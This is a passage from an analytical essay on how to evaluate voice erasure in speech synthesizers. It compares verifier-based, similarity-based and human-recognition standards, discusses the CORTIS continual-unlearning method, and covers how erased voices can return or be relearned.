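| Verifier | Listener who knows the target | Example | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Recognises the target | A good copy from an unaltered synthesizer | Any of the four discussed below |
| Accepts | Isn't fooled | The right vocal tone, with the wrong accent and a flat delivery | Account takeover |
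| Rejects | Recognises the target | A changed vocal tone, with the accent, rhythm and phrasing intact | Family-emergency fraud, false attribution or commercial imitation |
| Rejects | Isn't fooled | A random voice with ordinary phrasing | Little that depends on the voice |

VoiceBox probably illustrates the first row before Teacher-Guided Unlearning and the last row after it. However, no one tested the copies with a calibrated verifier or had people who knew the speakers judge them.

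The nearest measured case to the second row is the ASVspoof 5 attack that joined fragments of real recordings. The verifier could hardly distinguish its output from the target's voice, but the quality predictor easily detected it. A daughter who heard her father's voice with audible joins between the sounds would probably realise something was wrong, while an automated telephone line without a good spoofing detector might let the caller in.

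No published experiment has demonstrated the third row for an erased voice, but it is easy to imagine. A fraudster gives an erased synthesizer a voicemail greeting from a man in Glasgow. The output is deeper and huskier than his real voice, and a verifier rejects it, but it keeps his accent and hurried way of speaking. After reading the man's public posts, the fraudster also adds "it's only your old dad" to the script. The man's daughter believes it is him and puts the huskiness down to a cold.

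### Which listener matters for each harm

The verifier's decision matters most in account takeover, because the impostor has to pass verification. A human agent who then takes the call has usually never spoken to the customer and so can't recognise the voice. The agent might still notice that the speech is synthetic, which would stop the impostor however well the erasure had worked.

In family-emergency fraud, the fraudster has to convince a parent, grandparent or partner, and nobody runs a verifier on a family call. A low spoof acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of protection against it. A direct test would compare relatives who hear the erased voice under some pressure with relatives who hear a stranger's voice.

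False attribution means making someone appear to have said something they didn't. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received an automated call in a synthetic copy of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary, as Barrington and colleagues recount. Most of those voters would have known his voice from broadcasts, so they were more familiar with it than a stranger but less familiar than a relative. Researchers testing whether a public figure's voice has been erased should therefore recruit members of the public and ask them both whose voice it is and whether the recording is real. If a journalist later uses a speaker verification system to check a disputed recording, a rejection would help discredit a fake, but an acceptance could make it seem authentic.

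Unwanted commercial imitation uses a recognisable voice to attract or persuade customers. Live Science describes a case that overlaps with false attribution, in which con artists cloned the voice of Queensland Premier Steven Miles to promote a Bitcoin scam. An advertiser could also profit from a voice's resemblance to an actor's without deceiving anyone, for instance by stating that the voice is synthetic. To test whether an erased voice still resembles the actor's, an evaluator can ask members of the actor's audience whether it reminds them of anyone, and compare how often they name the actor for the erased copies and for synthetic strangers.

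## Whether failing authentication amounts to erasure

If a verifier rejects a synthesizer's imitations of someone but people who know that person still recognise the voice, it is debatable whether the voice has been erased. One case for saying that it has is based on harm:

1. Voice erasure exists to prevent impersonation.
2. Voice authentication is where impersonation does measurable damage.
3. So an erasure has succeeded when imitations of the target speaker pass authentication no more often than strangers do.

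None of the four erasure studies makes this argument in full. The closest precedent is the criterion for protected recordings in *Silence-the-Mimic*.

### Whether erasure exists to prevent impersonation

The best support for the first premise is what erasure researchers count as failure. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removing the influence of particular data from a model from suppressing what the model can produce. Removal doesn't guarantee suppression, since a model retrained without pictures of Spiderman might still draw something that looks like him. Retraining VoiceBox without ten speakers' recordings removed those recordings completely, but the model still copied the speakers' voices, and Kim and colleagues judged the result inadequate. That judgement makes sense only if the aim is to stop the model from producing the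 voice. Lertpetchpun and colleagues state this aim directly, as guarding against "impersonation and misuse at the level of the model itself".

But some people object to any imitation of their voice, even one that deceives nobody. Kim and colleagues (2025) say they aim to protect people who do not consent to having their identities replicated, and Lee and colleagues mention lack of consent alongside crime. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) used voices cloned from licensed recordings, but its ethics statement explains that a licence to use a recording does not necessarily permit generating new sentences in the speaker's voice.

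Preventing impersonation is a common reason for erasure, but not the only one. Suppose a company clones an audiobook narrator's voice and labels the result as synthetic. Nobody is deceived, but she has lost work and any say over what her voice reads. A standard based only on preventing impersonation would not cover her. Other people may only want a company to delete their data, and Bogen and colleagues note that a deletion request under European data protection law might be unrelated to a model's outputs.

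### Whether authentication is where the damage happens

An authentication system accepts or rejects the caller, so an evaluator can count the acceptances. A wrong acceptance can expose someone's bank account. Harm to a person's reputation, or to a parent frightened by a fake distress call, is much harder to count.

That makes authentication a convenient place to measure, but it doesn't show that most of the damage happens there. An acceptance rate measures how often an attack would work if someone tried it, not how often people try or how much they steal. In 2023 Lloyds Bank reported that it had not seen a synthetic voice used to defraud its customers, and large suppliers have since left the market. A lower acceptance rate does nothing for someone whose bank has never used voice login. *HEAR Who Said What* lists harassment, deceptive audio and the re-identification of speakers among the misuses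 of voice cloning, and none of these requires getting past a verifier.

The second premise is easier to defend if it claims only that authentication is where an evaluator can most easily measure one serious kind of damage. The conclusion must then be narrower too, because passing the test would show only that an erased synthesizer no longer helps cause that kind of damage. It could still help cause others.

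### Whether passing the test is enough

Suppose the narrator asks for her voice to be erased, and afterwards the synthesizer's imitations of her pass three verifiers no more often than synthetic voices of strangers do. By that comparison, the synthesizer gives an impostor no advantage against those verifiers.

She could still have good reason to complain despite this result. Regular listeners might recognise her pacing and her way of voicing dialogue, even in a recording that a verifier rejects. She might object to that imitation whether or not anyone mistakes it for her. Her own bank might also use a fourth verifier that picks up something the other three don't.

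Testing more verifiers reduces the last risk but can't eliminate it, because nobody can test verifiers that don't exist yet. Teacher-Guided Unlearning has a more ambitious goal. It trains the model to respond to a target speaker's clip as if there were no clip. If it did this perfectly, the output would contain no information from the clip. Every verifier, present or future, would then accept the output exactly as often as it accepts the original model's random voices reading the same text, and the narrator's listeners would be no more likely to recognise her in the output than in those random voices.

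An authentication test can show that a model falls short of this ideal but can't show that the model meets it. TruS isn't designed to meet the ideal, since it preserves the clip's intonation and emotion, which the narrator may consider as much a part of her voice as its pitch.

### A speaker who naturally sounds like the target

The harm-based standard can also be too strict, depending on which recordings it covers. Suppose Daniel has his voice erased but his brother Marc, who sounds like him, does not. Marc's real voice passes as Daniel's in 20% of attempts, compared with 1% for strangers. A synthesizer that copies Marc accurately will pass as Daniel about as often as Marc does, even if it no longer responds to Daniel's clips at all.

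If the standard applied to everything the synthesizer can produce, the company could meet it only by making Marc's copies worse. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this conflict in their 2025 paper, warning that protecting one person could restrict the technology for others with similar voices, but they don't propose a rule for deciding between them.

Kim and colleagues' experiment on similar voices suggests that erasure doesn't have to cause much of this damage. When a retained speaker's clip scored above 0.40 for similarity to a target's, Teacher-Guided Unlearning barely lowered the copy's similarity to the retained speaker. The researchers also found a weak positive correlation, of 0.14, between how similar a retained speaker's clip was to a target's and how good the copy was. The correlation would have been strongly negative if the model had mistaken similar speakers for targets.

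The experiment may not tell us much about brothers, though. A score just above 0.40 is unusual for two different people, but people with nearly identical voices could score higher. It also measured how well the model copied the similar speakers, not how often a verifier would accept those copies as the target.

Many people may sound enough like someone else to pass as them with a lenient verifier. Lertpetchpun and colleagues found that even copies of one speaker made by the unaltered StyleTTS2 had an average score against the closest of 14 other speakers that was high enough to pass at the default threshold. An impostor might get past such a verifier with a recording of another person who sounds like the target.

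The standard should therefore apply only to speech made from the target's own clips. Daniel's erasure can succeed even if copies of Marc's voice still pass as Daniel. Daniel is still at risk, because anyone with a clip of Marc can use it without Marc's help, but removing that risk would prevent Marc from using his own voice.

If erasure means removing data, a synthesizer can also achieve it without failing authentication. The retrained VoiceBox had no trace of the ten speakers' recordings, regardless of whether a verifier would have accepted its output as their speech.

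### Later requests can bring a voice back

An erasure that passes the test can later fail it after the company erases another person's voice. In 2026, Kim and colleagues erased speakers from VoiceBox one at a time, deleting each person's recordings before erasing the next speaker. With Teacher-Guided Unlearning, erasing a second speaker reversed about four-fifths of the drop in similarity to the first speaker's voice.

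The first speaker's voice can return because, while the model learns to ignore the second speaker, it is also trained to copy retained speakers, which reinforces its general ability to copy any clip. The new training data contains nothing that trains it to keep ignoring the first speaker. The company could include the first speaker's recordings each time, but it would then have to keep the data that the person asked it to delete.

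Kim and colleagues' remedy, called CORTIS, limits which weights can change and in what direction. It first gives every weight a score:

score = (F_new + ε) / (max(F_retained, F_earlier) + ε)

F is the Fisher information, which estimates how much a weight matters for a given task. The tasks are erasing the new speaker (F_new), copying retained speakers (F_retained), and erasing each previous speaker (F_earlier). The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Only the 30% of weights with the highest scores can change, which are those that matter for the new erasure and relatively little for anything the model has to preserve.

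CORTIS also records the main directions in which training moved the weights during each erasure. In later erasures it removes any part of a proposed change δ that lies along those directions:

δ′ = δ − U(Uᵀδ)

The columns of U are the recorded directions. TruS uses the same geometric operation to weaken a speaker's signal, but here it is applied to changes in the weights.

The table shows average similarities after three requests.

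| Method | Retained speakers | First target | Second target | Third target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered VoiceBox | 0.649 | 0.721 | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| Teacher-Guided | 0.582 | 0.603 | 0.546 | 0.180 |
| Sample-Guided | 0.315 | 0.233 | 0.101 | 0.192 |
| CORTIS without the direction limit | 0.546 | 0.334 | 0.397 | 0.120 |
| CORTIS | 0.557 | 0.172 | 0.148 | 0.124 |

Sample-Guided Unlearning kept all three targets suppressed but lost most of its ability to copy other speakers. Limiting which weights could change was not enough to protect the earlier erasures (fourth row). With both limits, CORTIS kept every target's similarity below 0.18 after five requests, although the first speaker's had reached 0.198 after the fourth. Similarity for retained speakers fell to 0.527.

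The third erasure took 3.5 hours with CORTIS. Redoing all three together with Teacher-Guided Unlearning took 87.5 hours and needed everyone's recordings.

This is good evidence that revival is avoidable, but it comes from five speakers and one synthesizer. The five also sounded unlike one another, with similarities of at most 0.233 between their average embeddings, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when Marc asks for erasure a month after Daniel. CORTIS also keeps Fisher scores and directions derived from the deleted recordings. Kim and colleagues reject a rival method partly because it stores whole models computed from such recordings. CORTIS stores much more limited information, but they don't test whether it reveals anything about the speaker.

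Under the harm-based standard, a result therefore applies to one version of the synthesizer, just as it applies to one version of the verifier. A company would have to retest every earlier target after each new erasure. Retesting needs recordings that the company should no longer have, so those people would have to supply new ones or trust that nothing had changed.

### What output tests miss inside the model

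The revived voice shows why a good test result is weak evidence about a model's weights. After the first erasure, the similarity between the first speaker's real and synthesized voices was about as low as that between two strangers' voices. The model then regained the ability to copy that voice without any further training on the speaker's recordings. It had evidently learned to make an exception for one person while keeping the general skill of copying voices, which it needs for the retained speakers.

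An output test checks how a model responds to particular inputs, and models with very different internals can respond in the same way. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) used this to fake unlearning in image classifiers. One method retrained only the final layer, which turns the model's internal description of an image into a label. Another left the model unchanged but intercepted the images it was supposed to have forgotten and returned answers typical of images it had never seen. Output tests accepted the two fakes as genuine unlearning 97.0% and 97.7% of the time, respectively. A test that compared internal signals before and after the supposed unlearning rejected more than 99% of the fakes.

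Unlearning done in good faith can also leave traces. In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) applied four unlearning methods to small models trained on tabular data, such as medical and credit records. All four methods passed the usual output tests. Cosma and Finke then compared each model's internal representations with those of a model retrained without the forgotten records. The representations matched slightly less closely for forgotten records than for retained ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 10 of 12 combinations of method and amount forgotten. In models trained on face images, a related measure detected traces of individual identities that none of the tested methods fully removed.

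Neither study examines speech synthesis, and their methods don't transfer to it directly. In their main comparison, Cosma and Finke treat a retrained model as the ideal, but a retrained zero-shot synthesizer still copies the voice. An internal test for speech would need a different definition of success, and researchers have not yet agreed on one.

Still, voice erasure has a close parallel to the intercepted images. A safeguard that recognises a target speaker's clip and replaces or steers it leaves the synthesizer's weights unchanged. The system could pass an authentication test, and this may be enough to stop outsiders from copying the voice if a company runs the synthesizer on its own servers. But if the company publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the safeguard. Lertpetchpun and colleagues give this as their reason for altering the weights instead.

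Altering the weights makes recovery harder but doesn't rule it out. In 2025, Kim and colleagues tried to reverse Teacher-Guided Unlearning by training the altered VoiceBox on recordings of the ten erased speakers. With 15 minutes of audio per speaker, average similarity rose from 0.169 to 0.735, slightly above the original 0.708. With one minute per speaker, it barely changed, at 0.162. In both cases the model lost much of its ability to copy other people's voices.

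Kim and colleagues argue that the successful attempt taught the model ten voices rather than restoring the original, and that an attacker could do the same with other synthesizers. That may be right, but the experiment has no comparison with speakers who had not been erased. If the model relearned erased voices with less audio or training than it needed to learn new ones, that would suggest it had retained something about them. The failure with one minute of audio rules out one simple attack, and the 2026 paper leaves deliberate attempts to recover voices for future work.

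### Other synthesizers can still copy the voice

An impostor who finds that one synthesizer no longer copies a voice can try another, and some services do little to prevent this. With *Alania-2*, a user who wants a quick clone only has to state that the speaker has consented. More elaborate clones require a live reading that matches the speaker's voice.

Suppose three synthesizers' copies of Daniel's voice pass his bank's verifier 60%, 55% and 20% of the time. Erasing his voice from the first synthesizer could cut its rate to 1%, the same rate as for strangers' voices. The erasure would have worked, but Daniel would be hardly safer from an impostor willing to switch to the second synthesizer, who would still succeed 55% of the time.

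The erasure still serves a purpose. Some impostors will use whatever synthesizer is convenient and give up if it fails. Daniel can also reasonably ask a company not to supply a tool for impersonating him, even if others do. Each further company that erases his voice leaves impostors with fewer good options.

An authentication test can support the claim that a model no longer enables the harm, but only for the verifiers tested. It can't show that the person is now safe, because that also depends on every other available synthesizer, the services the person uses and the people who might receive a fake call. Bogen and colleagues make the related point that technical suppression methods in general can't control what people do with a model's outputs.

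### What each standard lets a developer claim

The similarity, authentication and recognition standards support different statements about the same synthesizer.

| Standard | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | On average, the output resembles the person's clip no more than a stranger's voice does, according to a named embedding network | How many individual recordings a verifier would accept |
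| Authentication | Named verifiers, at stated thresholds, accept the output as the person about as rarely as they accept synthetic strangers | Other verifiers, and whether people recognise the voice |
| Recognition | Listeners with a stated relationship to the person identify them about as rarely as they do from synthetic strangers | Whether a verifier accepts the voice, and whether people who know the person better would recognise it |

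Which result matters most depends on the harm the person fears. Similarity is useful while developing a method, but of the three it is the least informative about any particular harm. A developer who wants to tell the public that a model no longer imitates someone needs good results on both authentication and recognition. In 2025, Kim and colleagues likewise called for both quantitative evaluation and subjective analysis as evidence that a model no longer replicates a voice.

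These results, even together, wouldn't justify telling someone "we have deleted your voice from the model". They also don't meet the goal Kim and colleagues set for service providers, that an opted-out voice "cannot be regenerated under any circumstances". In Bogen and colleagues' terms, current erasure methods suppress a voice rather than remove it, so "suppressed" would be more accurate than "erased".

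A company that had run the authentication test could truthfully write to Daniel: "When someone gives our current synthesizer a recording of you, the three verifiers we tested accept the resulting speech as yours about as rarely as they accept a stranger's. We have not tested whether your family would recognise the voice as yours, and other companies' synthesizers may still be able to copy it."
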